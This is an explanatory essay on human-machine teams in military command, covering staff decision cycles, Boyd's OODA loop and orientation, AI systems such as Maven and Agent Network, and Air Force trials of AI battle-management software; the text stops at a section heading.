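# Human-Machine Teams in Military Command: Decision Cycles, Orientation and Novel Situations

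## How a headquarters decides, and where machines now help

Human-machine teams in military command are groups of officers and software that depend on each other's work to direct armed forces. The officers hold the authority, while the software combines sensor reports, nominates targets, drafts plans and writes summaries, tasks that staff officers in many headquarters still do by hand. Armed forces have bought such software mainly for its speed. It is less clear whether the software also improves a commander's grasp of events, especially events its designers did not foresee.

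Much of the public evidence comes from the US Department of Defense. Under a 2025 executive order, it also calls itself the Department of War, although only Congress can change the official name (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). "The Pentagon", the name of its headquarters building, refers to the department under either name.

### Commander and staff

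A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a force and answers for what it does. Command and control means that authority, together with the people, procedures and systems through which the commander exercises it. The leader of a small unit can see most of what matters and can decide by looking and talking. In an air campaign, reports on the enemy, the weather, fuel, damaged aircraft and the wishes of higher headquarters come in all day, faster than anyone could read them, and the commander has to make decisions in the meantime. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, armies have staffs for this reason, to spread the load over many officers who each hold part of the information and pass a judgement up to the commander.

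The slices follow a pattern that most Western forces share. An intelligence section studies the enemy, an operations section runs the current fight, a logistics section looks after fuel and ammunition, and further sections handle plans, communications and personnel. Each keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of its own area and what it allows the force to do. A good logistics estimate tells the commander that the fuel will last two more days at the present rate of flying, not just how many tonnes are in store. According to the same essay, the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs present raw data without the conclusion. Growth adds to the difficulty, because every new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with all the others. Going from six sections to eight raises the number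 of pairs that may need to talk to each other from 15 to 28.

When a decision is needed, the staff turns its estimates into courses of action, which are candidate plans for the commander that set out who will do what, where, when and with which means. Officers check that the force can carry out each plan, that the likely losses are acceptable, and that the plans differ enough to offer a real choice. The commander picks one, changes one or sends the staff back to work. The staff then issues orders, receives reports and begins the sequence again. This repeating sequence is called the decision cycle, and its best-known model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the US Air Force officer John Boyd.

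A kill chain is a narrower sequence, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, an analyst watching drone video notices a vehicle that may be a missile launcher. Other sensors confirm its identity and position and track it if it moves. The staff chooses an aircraft and a weapon, considers the law of war and the civilians nearby, and obtains approval. The crew fires, and someone examines the wreckage to judge whether a second strike is necessary. A failure at any step stops the strike or, worse, sends it to the wrong place.

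### Following one decision through

Rerouting aircraft after their home base is damaged is a standard Air Force planning task, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. The site lists it in a report on an autumn 2025 experiment in which software did better than officers at drafting plans. The task is a good example because its arithmetic is simple.

Suppose that missiles crater a runway while twelve of the base's fighters are in the air. Each has fuel for 60 minutes and must land with 15 in reserve, which leaves 45 minutes of flying. A northern base is 20 minutes away but has parking for only six. An eastern base is 40 minutes away, has room for all twelve and stocks the right missiles, but it belongs to another country, whose government must agree. A tanker aircraft 15 minutes away could refuel the fighters so that they can reach a safer base far to the rear, but a group of bombers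 needs the same tanker tonight.

No single officer knows all of this. The operations section knows the fuel states and positions, logistics knows the parking and the missile stocks, intelligence can estimate which bases the enemy might hit next, and a political adviser knows how the foreign government is likely to answer. Together they might offer the commander three courses of action. The fighters could divide between north and east, which spreads the risk but splits the unit. They could all go east and be ready to fight again by evening. Or they could refuel and withdraw to the rear, but then the bombers would have to wait. The best choice depends on how much the commander values tonight's bombing, the fighters' safety and the neighbour's goodwill, and that can't be calculated.

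If the fighters circle where they are, the eastern base will be out of reach after five minutes (45 less 40), which rules out two of the three plans. Software that holds current figures for fuel, distance and parking can produce the options in seconds, whereas a staff that spends ten minutes on the telephone while the fighters circle will lose those two plans.

Political permission to use a base is harder to put in a table than the condition of its runways. Around the start of the American war with Iran on 28 February 2026, which the US calls Operation Epic Fury, Spain refused the use of its bases and airspace for the campaign. Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*, which draws on the newspaper El País, reports that fifteen American tankers then left the Spanish bases of Morón and Rota for France and Germany over one weekend. The runways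 were undamaged, so a planning tool that checked only their condition would have kept offering both bases.

Software did help in that episode. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays an account that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, assessed airfields after Spain blocked access by using AI agents, programs that work through a task of several steps without a person prompting each one. The command had also moved data scientists onto its operations floor, alongside the duty officers. Vincent's (2026) *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* describes how the commander's political adviser faced a flood of State Department cables, and the engineers built a tool to pick out and summarise those that touched on bases and overflight. People had recognised that the cables mattered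 before the engineers built the tool. Another tool gave the commander a summary of the last 24 hours in about 15 seconds, where four or five people had once needed hours. The figures come from one official of the command, and The Vanguard USA found no independent check of them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the software described so far is decision support, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The same algorithm can serve in either. A program that recognises missile launchers in drone video is decision support if it draws a box on an analyst's screen for a person to act on, and part of an autonomous weapon if its output releases the drone's bomb with no person acting in between.

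Military writers describe a person's position relative to the decision cycle as in, on or out of the loop. An imagined defence system for the cratered air base can illustrate all three. With a human in the loop, the system tracks an incoming missile and proposes a shot, but fires only if an officer approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it, if the few seconds available are enough. With a human out of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene.

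These labels give limited information because each describes only one step. An officer may be in the loop for approving a strike but out of it for the sorting that came before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American commanders can have software generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. An officer who approves a target on such a list has judged that target, but has probably not seen the candidates that the software ranked too low to show, or the older data it used to draw up the list.

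Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee that the person has time to think. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited software with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officers are supposed to have reviewed every target. The reviews may have been thorough, since many officers share such work and some targets had probably been on file for years, but neither the strike rate alone nor the phrase "human in the loop" is enough to establish whether they were.

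### What is in use in late 2026

Stanley had in mind the Maven Smart System, now the main AI platform of the US military. The American company Palantir builds it, and it grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery. Maven combines satellite pictures, radar, flight paths, ship positions and intelligence reports in one display, and its detection models mark possible targets. It also covers later steps of the kill chain. In a presentation that Klare describes, Stanley said that Maven can identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and propose courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports Palantir's position that the software makes no lethal decisions and that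 people select and approve the targets.

Maven has spread quickly. Harper reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that by the end of the fiscal year in September Maven become a programme of record, a status that brings stable, long-term funding. Since 1 October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can have accounts. Previously only selected commands could, and only on a secret network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Routine staff reporting has thus begun to move onto the same platform as targeting.

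One component of Maven changed for reasons unrelated to its performance. Since late 2024 Maven had included Claude, a language model (software that reads and produces text) from Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from national security systems. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and others for the same role. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's actions illegal. Officers who had learned where one model tends to go wrong would have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement.

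GenAI.mil is a portal through which the Pentagon offers commercial chatbots to its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models were added on 31 August 2026. It had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These versions of the chatbots are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, so they are suited mainly to paperwork such as planning documents, policy, logistics and administration. This work isn't targeting, but it includes the drafts and summaries from which staff officers build their estimates, and a mistake in a summary can pass through several levels of a headquarters before anyone checks the original.

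The newest of the American projects, Agent Network, is meant to support commanders more directly. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026, with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds, while people keep the decisions on targets. First uses will include military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes the scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Agent Network is much less mature than Maven. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported that testing and operational evaluation still lay ahead at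 launch, so "within seconds" is best read as a design goal.

Other countries are both buying and building such systems. In late November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for a version of Maven that it will call Saturn (Jones 2026, *Poland signs AI deal with 'controversial' US tech firm Palantir*). Saturn is meant to combine data into one picture and suggest courses of action, leaving decisions to authorised military leaders. Ukraine and NATO already use Palantir's technology, according to Fakti's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*. The Polish defence ministry says that servers and encryption keys will stay in Polish hands, and it is developing two systems of its own, Airon and Nefryt, which could one day replace the American one. Japan first used Maven in 2026, on a network that US Pacific forces share with their partners. China may have a different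 motive, since War on the Rocks reads its procurement documents as presenting decision-support software partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses among its own officers.

### A fast cycle and a wrong picture

The twelve fighters are still in the air. Suppose the headquarters has an excellent planning system, which sends them all to the eastern base within seconds, well inside the five minutes. Every figure it used was correct. But the enemy had cratered the first runway because the eastern base was the only one in reach with room for twelve, and has a second salvo ready for when they are parked there in rows. The officers mistook the trap for bad luck, and the software's efficient plan sent the fighters into it because the software had no input for the enemy's purpose.

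A slower staff might have made the same mistake, but it might also have included an officer with time to ask why the enemy had chosen that runway. War on the Rocks raises a similar worry, warning that an adversary could feed decoys and false signals to a headquarters that has cut too many of its analysts, and that fluent machine output can hide a weak assumption. The worry extends to real cases, although Maven's part in the American strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab remains unclear. Speed did help the fighters by keeping the eastern base within reach, but it is less clear that a faster cycle helps when the people at the centre of it have misunderstood the situation.

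## Boyd's loop and the place of orientation in it

The officers in the imagined air-base emergency read every report correctly and decided in time, but they misunderstood what was happening. John Boyd would have called this a failure of orientation, the second part of his OODA loop. Orientation means making sense of what one observes, and rebuilding that understanding when it fails. Boyd came to regard it as the most important part of the loop, although the commonly taught version gives all four parts equal weight.

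### From a dogfight to a headquarters

Boyd (1927–1997) was a fighter pilot and instructor who wrote the first manual on jet air combat. He retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent the next two decades on briefings about how people win and lose all kinds of conflict. He wrote very little continuous prose. The briefings were slides that he kept changing after talking to audiences, so there is no final text. Boyd's (2018) *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* reproduces the most widely copied version, from August 1987. Grant Hammond, who edited the volume, has seen 18 other versions.

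The longest briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", begins with air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy fast enough to switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another, which he called a fast transient. A defender could use it to make an attacker overshoot, and an attacker could use it to stay inside a defender's hard turn. He then generalized well beyond air combat, arguing that anyone who wants to win should work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's loop. His examples included American F-86 fighters against Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea and the German defeat of France in 1940. In a later briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control", he wrote that the OODA loop could be thought of as the command and control loop.

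### The circle and the sketch

Most people first meet the loop as a circle of four steps taken in order, as in *Beyond the OODA Loop* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Some of Boyd's admirers insist that he never taught it as a sequence, but others concede that he did. DNI, a defence website that reviewed the main academic study of Boyd, says he briefed the loop that way many times, and Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that he was still doing so in 1989. Both sites promote Boyd's ideas, so they have little reason to invent this.

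The DNI review explains that a strict sequence is a poor model because living things keep observing while they decide. A pilot who looked away from the enemy to decide would soon be shot down. Headquarters don't work in sequence either, because reports keep arriving while the staff compares plans.

Boyd redrew the loop for his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing". Early in 1995 he mailed a pencil draft to his colleague Chet Richards and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. According to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards's own account, the two men argued mostly about which arrows inside the orientation box should be solid or dashed and where they should point. Boyd dated the briefing 28 June 1995. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 volume, but Air University's *Errata* contains the complete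 version.

The drawing still has four boxes in a row. Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the effects of one's own actions. Arrows marked "feed forward" run from observation to orientation, decision and action, and feedback runs back to observation. Boyd also labelled the decision box "hypothesis" and the action box "test", so choosing a plan means guessing how the world works, and carrying it out shows whether the guess was right.

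The sketch also has two arrows that the circle lacks. Both start at orientation, and Boyd labelled both "implicit guidance and control". One goes directly to action and skips the decision box. At the air base, a duty officer who hears that missiles have hit the runway might tell the twelve pilots to save fuel before anyone has held a meeting. Her training connects the situation to the response without her comparing options, and most of what a skilled person does in a day happens like this.

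The other arrow goes back to observation, because orientation affects what people look for, whom they ask and which reports they believe. The duty officer asks about fuel and parking because those mattered in earlier emergencies, and she doesn't ask why the enemy chose that runway. Everything she then learns will fit her picture of the situation, because her questions came from it. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* calls this effect of orientation on observation "incestuous amplification". An opponent can cause it, but a force can also do it to itself, and the article gives targeting decisions in drone warfare as an example.

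### What Boyd put into orientation

The orientation box in the 1995 sketch has five items: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means taking ideas apart and recombining them. Boyd did little to explain genetic heritage, which presumably covers traits all people share, such as limited attention. Cultural traditions would include those of a nation and those of an air force, such as a habit of treating a damaged runway as an engineering problem.

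In "Organic Design" (1987), Boyd described orientation as images or impressions of the world that come from genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experiences and unfolding circumstances, all of which happen to a person. By 1995 he had made unfolding circumstances an input to observation instead, and had added analysis and synthesis to orientation, which are work that a person can do well, badly or not at all.

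The 1987 slides already called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the focal point of an effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. People's experience in current loops also shapes their orientation in later ones. *Science, Strategy and War*, Dutch officer Frans Osinga's (2005) doctoral thesis, is the fullest reconstruction of where these ideas came from and the basis for the study that DNI reviewed. In *On War #235 John Boyd's Book*, Lind, who worked with Boyd for about 15 years, takes Osinga's central point to be that the loop cannot sum up Boyd's work.

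A headquarters is made up of many people, so Boyd also had to explain how a group orients itself. He argued that people with different skills who repeatedly face the same variety of situations together form similar pictures and learn to trust each other, so they need few words. A commander can then state a purpose and leave subordinates to choose how to achieve it, which armed forces call mission command. Orders get shorter, and an enemy who intercepts them learns less.

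People who share a picture of a situation can also all be wrong, and the same briefing includes an example, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, of a commander who guarded against that. In the war of June 1967 the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish received the usual reports, and a signals staff listened to his divisions' radio traffic around the clock. He also flew by helicopter from unit to unit to see his subordinates' eyes and hear their tone of voice, and he sent members of his own staff to follow two of the divisions and report separately. Once, while listening in himself, he realised that a subordinate's headquarters was forming an entirely false impression of the battle, and he corrected it. He could do so because he had several independent sources and compared them.

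Boyd warned that a command system that makes its members attend mainly to each other and to internal procedure will lose touch with events and break down. By the end of "Organic Design" he disliked the phrase "command and control" in his own title because he thought it suggested mechanical direction from the top. He proposed "appreciation and leadership" instead. By appreciation he meant a clear perception of what is going on, gained without interfering with the people doing the work.

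### Taking a picture apart and building another

In his short 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation", Boyd described how orientation changes. He illustrated the process in a later briefing with four scenes: a skier on a slope, a motorboat in Florida, a bicycle ride in spring, and a child looking at toy tanks with rubber treads. Taking only the skis, outboard motor, handlebars and treads from these scenes and putting them together makes a snowmobile.

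The essay describes the steps in general terms. A person starts with several concepts, each made of parts that seem to belong together. The first step, which Boyd called destructive deduction, separates the parts from their wholes and leaves a confusing heap of pieces. The second, creative induction, finds something that some of the pieces have in common and uses it to connect them into a new whole. The separation must come first because pieces still tied to their old concepts can't form a new one. The person then checks that the new concept can be traced back to its parts without contradiction and that it matches what they observe. If it fails, they keep the parts that fit together and try again.

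For the headquarters at the air base, the old concept is "the enemy hit our runway and we must find another". Its pieces are the crater, the twelve fighters in the air, the distance to the eastern base, and that base's undamaged runway. An officer who stops treating the undamaged runway as good luck can connect the same pieces into a different concept, in which the enemy has left one base usable, the fighters will have to go there, and they will then be parked in the open. She can form this concept without a new report, although she would need one to confirm it.

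Boyd thought that such rebuilding can never end. Once a concept works, people stop looking for alternatives and refine the one they have, and the finer their observations become, the more oddities they find. His notes credit much of this to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Boyd wanted a stronger foundation, however, and looked for it in mathematics and physics. He cited Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent logical system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder grows in a closed system, and Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he wrote as

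ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m

Here ΔV and ΔQ are the uncertainties in a body's velocity and position, m is its mass, and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Boyd concluded from Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's principle and the second law of thermodynamics that nobody can determine the character of a system from within it, and that trying only produces confusion.

This argument is weak as physics. For a missile launcher of ten tonnes, h/m is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸ square metres per second, so the uncertainty principle puts no practical limit on what a drone can measure. Boyd knew that the effect shrinks as mass grows, and used the principle to illustrate what happens when observer and observed are hard to tell apart. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, and a headquarters is not one. Spinuzzi (2015), in *Reading :: Conceptual Spiral*, reports a common complaint that Boyd taught himself across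 many fields without the rigour of any one of them, and sometimes forced together ideas that did not fit.

Boyd's practical claim does not depend on his arguments from physics. In "Conceptual Spiral", a later briefing, he argued that people whose theories come from one range of information will find it harder and harder to understand events outside that range, unless they use the new information to change the theories. He also saw mismatches as useful, because if ideas always matched the world, nobody would have a reason to form new ones. For a staff, this means a report that doesn't fit its current understanding deserves more attention than one that does, though a busy headquarters will be tempted to set it aside.

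### Getting inside an opponent's loop

In the simple version of Boyd's idea, one side gets inside its opponent's loop by completing its own loop faster. By the time the opponent has responded to the first move, the second has already made the response useless. INFORMS (2010), an operations research society, complains that writers often reduce Boyd's work to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. On the jacket of Osinga's *Science, strategy and war* (2007), the publisher also calls the usual reading incomplete.

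In his "Patterns of Conflict" slides, Boyd set out the aim of compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's. Acting quickly achieves the first, but the second requires interfering with the opponent's understanding, by hiding or distorting what he can observe and by acting in ways that fit no pattern he knows. An opponent who sees activity that seems both threatening and ambiguous will overreact to some things and underreact to others. He may still decide quickly, but he will be working from a false picture of the situation.

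The air-base trap can be read in this way. With its excellent software, the headquarters completed its loop in seconds, while the enemy may have spent a week on the plan. The enemy was still inside the headquarters' loop because it could predict what the headquarters would observe, how it would interpret the crater, and where it would send the aircraft. Hammond, summarising the briefings, names four qualities that Boyd wanted in a force: variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. Variety includes denying the opponent a pattern to recognise, and rapidity includes knowing when to slow down. *Speed versus Quickness* cites a similar North Vietnamese saying, that the Americans might control the clocks but the North Vietnamese controlled the time.

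### Objections to the loop

Many critics find the loop too simple to be a theory because everybody looks, thinks, chooses and acts, so a diagram of this fits any activity. One reply is that simplicity is a virtue. Hammond quotes the British strategist Colin Gray, who admitted that the loop might seem too humble for grand theory but still ranked it as one. Boyd's followers more often reply that the critics have the wrong diagram. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* contrasts the 1995 sketch with plan-do-check-act, a cycle that factories use to improve a process. A team follows plan-do-check-act as a method, whereas the OODA loop represents how a person or organisation deals with its surroundings all the time.

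That reply answers the charge of simplicity but makes the theory hard to test. If orientation includes genes, culture, experience, news and thought, a historian can blame any defeat on poor orientation afterwards. A useful version would let an observer judge, before the outcome, which of two headquarters is better oriented, but Boyd left no measure for that.

Others object that the loop makes speed the goal. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, accept the loop as a theory of winning and losing but not as a design for a headquarters. The loop leaves out planning, delays, the commander's concept of the operation and the conditions for stopping, so the obvious thing left to improve is its pace. They fear that a headquarters that optimises its cycle with AI may keep recommending actions quickly while failing to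 recognise an unexpected event. Boyd's defenders can point to Hammond's remark about slowing down and to the central place of orientation. But in the opening slides of "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd calls for a faster tempo, quick observations and quick kills, and a reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that speed was his goal.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. In a dogfight, one person does all four parts of the loop, sees the enemy directly and learns within seconds whether a manoeuvre worked. In a theatre, the whole region of a campaign, thousands of people each do a fraction of the work, and the result of a decision may take weeks to appear. The commander may also have to judge whether to fight at all, a question that doesn't come up once a dogfight has begun. Boyd's answer was that shared orientation can link the many small loops. That may hold for a division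 that has trained together for years, but it is less convincing for a headquarters assembled from several services and allied countries at the start of a crisis.

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked twelve people with experience of command and control whether Boyd's loop was a good metaphor for joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of all its services so that combat decisions take hours instead of days. Seven said it was, two said it was not, two thought it possible, and one didn't know.

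The comments are more informative than the count. One supporter usually heard the term applied to single units but thought similar principles held for a theatre. Another respondent thought the loop fitted active fighting better than the long period of deterrence before it, when there is usually enough warning not to hurry. One of the two opponents thought the loop might be useful for tactics but was useless above that level, and preferred a network whose nodes are people, machines and organisations. The other said that a joint operation has many cycles running at once, in different services and alliances, and that the military's six-phase targeting process might fit better. One person who broadly liked the loop complained that many officers use it as a crutch, which they said Boyd never intended. All twelve worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey, and five could not say how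 an all-domain team is organised, so the answers are opinions about a plan that few of them had seen in practice.

### Rival models, and how each would notice the trap

Boyd explained why mental pictures of a situation go wrong and how people build new ones. He wrote much less about the moment when someone in a headquarters realises that the picture is wrong. Several psychologists have proposed different models of that moment.

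The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer extended Boyd's loop. Simpson and colleagues, who build on his "dynamic OODA loop", explain that he made each function of a headquarters explicit and added the delays between them. These delays limit how much a faster decision shortens the cycle. Suppose that reports take 60 minutes to arrive, the staff needs 20 to decide, aircraft need 100 to launch and reach the target, and assessing the strike takes another 180. Software that cuts the decision to one minute shortens the cycle from 360 minutes to 341, or by about 5 per cent. With decisions that fast, the commander may also make several more before seeing the result of the first. In Brehmer's model, a headquarters finds out that it was wrong mainly from the effects of what it did, so the one at the air base would find out when the second salvo lands.

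In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. The commanders recognised a situation as a familiar type, which brought to mind a suitable action and expectations about what would happen next. They then imagined carrying out the action and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision. It resembles Boyd's direct arrow from orientation to action, but adds expectations that alert commanders when events do not unfold as they predicted.

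In Klein's best-known case, a fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been with a fire of that size. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. An officer who had lived through many missile attacks might feel a similar unease at the air base, since an enemy trying to ground the fighters would normally also have hit the largest runway within their reach.

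The lieutenant's alarm depended on years of fighting fires, in which he had quickly learned whether he was right. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of intuition, later agreed that expert hunches deserve trust only in regular environments where people get practice and feedback. Few officers have commanded in more than one or two wars. Recognition is also risky in a novel situation, because an expert may see a familiar type that isn't there.

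In their data/frame account of sensemaking, Klein and others went on to describe what people do after the alarm. A frame is a story, map or plan that connects the facts. Facts suggest a frame, and the frame determines which facts are worth collecting. When something doesn't fit, people can question the frame, compare it with another or replace it. They can also keep it and explain the odd fact away, which is often correct, since sensors fail and reports are garbled. The account explains why warnings so often have no effect. The officers at the air base could explain the untouched eastern runway by supposing that the enemy had run short of missiles, and nothing in their reports would contradict them. Comparing frames would give them something to check. A trap would probably require reconnaissance drones over the eastern base, whereas there is no reason to expect drones if the crater is bad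 luck, so somebody should look for them.

David Bryant, a Canadian defence scientist, built this search into the cycle itself. He argued that commanders begin with a plan, whereas the OODA loop begins with observation, as if they waited for events. The four parts of his model are critique, explore, compare and adapt. The staff first asks which of the plan's assumptions would ruin it if they were false. It then looks specifically for evidence on those assumptions, compares the evidence with the plan, and decides whether to ignore the difference, change the method or change the goal.

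To critique the plan for the twelve fighters, the staff would need to ask only what has to stay true at the eastern base for the next few hours. The runway has to stay open, the host government has to keep its word, and the enemy has to leave the base alone. Examining the third condition would expose the trap before any salvo, without relying on a veteran's unease. Bryant's method takes time, which in this case is five minutes at most, and it depends on the staff's ability to list its own assumptions. The officers never wrote down that the enemy had picked its target without thinking about their next move, because they did not realize they were assuming it.

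## What machines speed up, and by how much

A staff may not have the several minutes it takes to list the assumptions behind a plan. Software that does the routine work faster could free up that time. The time saved depends on which steps of the decision cycle the software shortens and how long people need to check its output.

### Faster observing

Fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one picture. Suppose a radar puts a vehicle 10.0 kilometres along a road, give or take 200 metres, and a drone puts a vehicle at 10.3 kilometres, give or take 100. The program first checks whether the reports could describe the same vehicle. Two such measurements of a single vehicle would typically differ by about 224 metres (the square root of 200² + 100²). The gap of 300 metres is only 1.3 times that, so the program treats the reports as one vehicle. It then averages the positions, weighting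 each by one divided by its error squared, so the drone's report counts four times as much as the radar's. The merged position is 10.24 kilometres, with an error of about 90 metres, smaller than that of either sensor. A computer can do this for thousands of pairs of reports in a second, whereas an officer with a map could do it for one pair. The same calculation would also wrongly merge two launchers parked 300 metres apart and display them as one.

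Detection software learns from images in which people have marked the objects of interest. It scores how closely each part of a new image resembles, say, a missile launcher, and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day and ten of them show a launcher. A detector that finds nine of the ten launchers and wrongly flags one in a hundred empty images will flag about 109 images. At 30 seconds per image, an analyst would need 83 hours to review the full set but less than one hour to review the flagged images. An analyst who reviews only the flagged images would miss the tenth launcher. A lower threshold might catch it, but would also flag more empty images.

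The flagged objects are then ranked, typically by how much the commander cares about that type of target, how certain the identification is, and how soon the object may move.

Few public measurements of these steps exist. Stanley's remark about the separate systems that Maven replaced suggests that Maven saves a lot of time, but it isn't a measurement. The best public numbers come from US Air Force trials, which mostly measured what happens after an object has appeared on the display.

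### From an object on the display to a plan

The trials are based on the Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, Colonel Jonathan Zall developed it in 2022 to divide command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the direction of aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each decision feeds into the next, and the Air Force has concentrated its experiments on three consecutive ones.

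The first, "perceive actionable entity", determines which actions towards an object are possible, permitted and worthwhile. These may include rescue or resupply as well as strikes. In "match effectors", the battle manager decides which weapon or other means, such as a jammer, best suits the chosen action. "Generate battle courses of action" adds everything else the action needs from start to finish, such as tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and protection against air defences.

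This work is slow by hand because the parts depend on each other. To plan a strike on one launcher, officers might have to choose among eight aircraft, three types of weapon, four jammers, three tankers and five take-off times, which makes 1,440 combinations. They use experience to pick a few that look promising. A program can test every combination against fuel, range, timing and the rules of engagement, discard those that fail, and rank the rest by the commander's priorities. Each test is simple arithmetic, so the search can finish in seconds.

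### The three trials of 2025

The Air Force tested software for these decisions, one decision at a time, in a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each event ran for about two weeks in Las Vegas, where companies and Air Force programmers wrote the software and battle managers tried it and told them what to change. Most of the published figures come from Air Force press articles and officers who ran the trials, so they warrant some caution.

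DASH 1, in April 2025, covered which actions are open against an object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, describes how American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software handled more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate close to the human one.

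Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* notes that the Air Force called this an initial analysis. Crews always used the software in the second scenario, so practice may explain part of the gain. If the error rate stayed the same while the number of valid solutions tripled, someone has to find three times as many wrong ones.

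DASH 2, in July 2025, covered matching weapons to targets. Developers from six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do the job unaided, built their tools, and tested them in 45-minute simulations. At the end, crews without software competed against crews with it. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took roughly 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes. The software generated 10 courses of action and the operators 3.

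Some of the ten would not have worked. The general gave the example of software choosing a weapon that finds its target with an infrared sensor when clouds would blind the sensor. Such a weapon could have the right range, timing and explosive power and still be useless because the developers had left out the weather. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in such checks.

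The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software generated options in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 for each problem. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, a rate that would leave 90 invalid options in a list of 300, but a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

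These figures are hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the series, saying that the software was sixteen times faster, but eight seconds against 16 minutes would make it 120 times faster. Ten options is also about three times as many as three, not 30 times. One airman put the unaided time at about 10 minutes. The officers may have been measuring different things, such as the time the software needs to calculate and the time a crew needs to choose with its help. None of the three accounts explains the differences, but all report that the software was much faster.

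The crews also gained a wider choice of systems. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools, which Air Force battle managers rarely use. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He added that he lacked the training to use other services' systems fully. Software that lists every available system can help someone in his position consider more options. However, the unfamiliar systems also mean that the human times came from people working partly outside their usual work.

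### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

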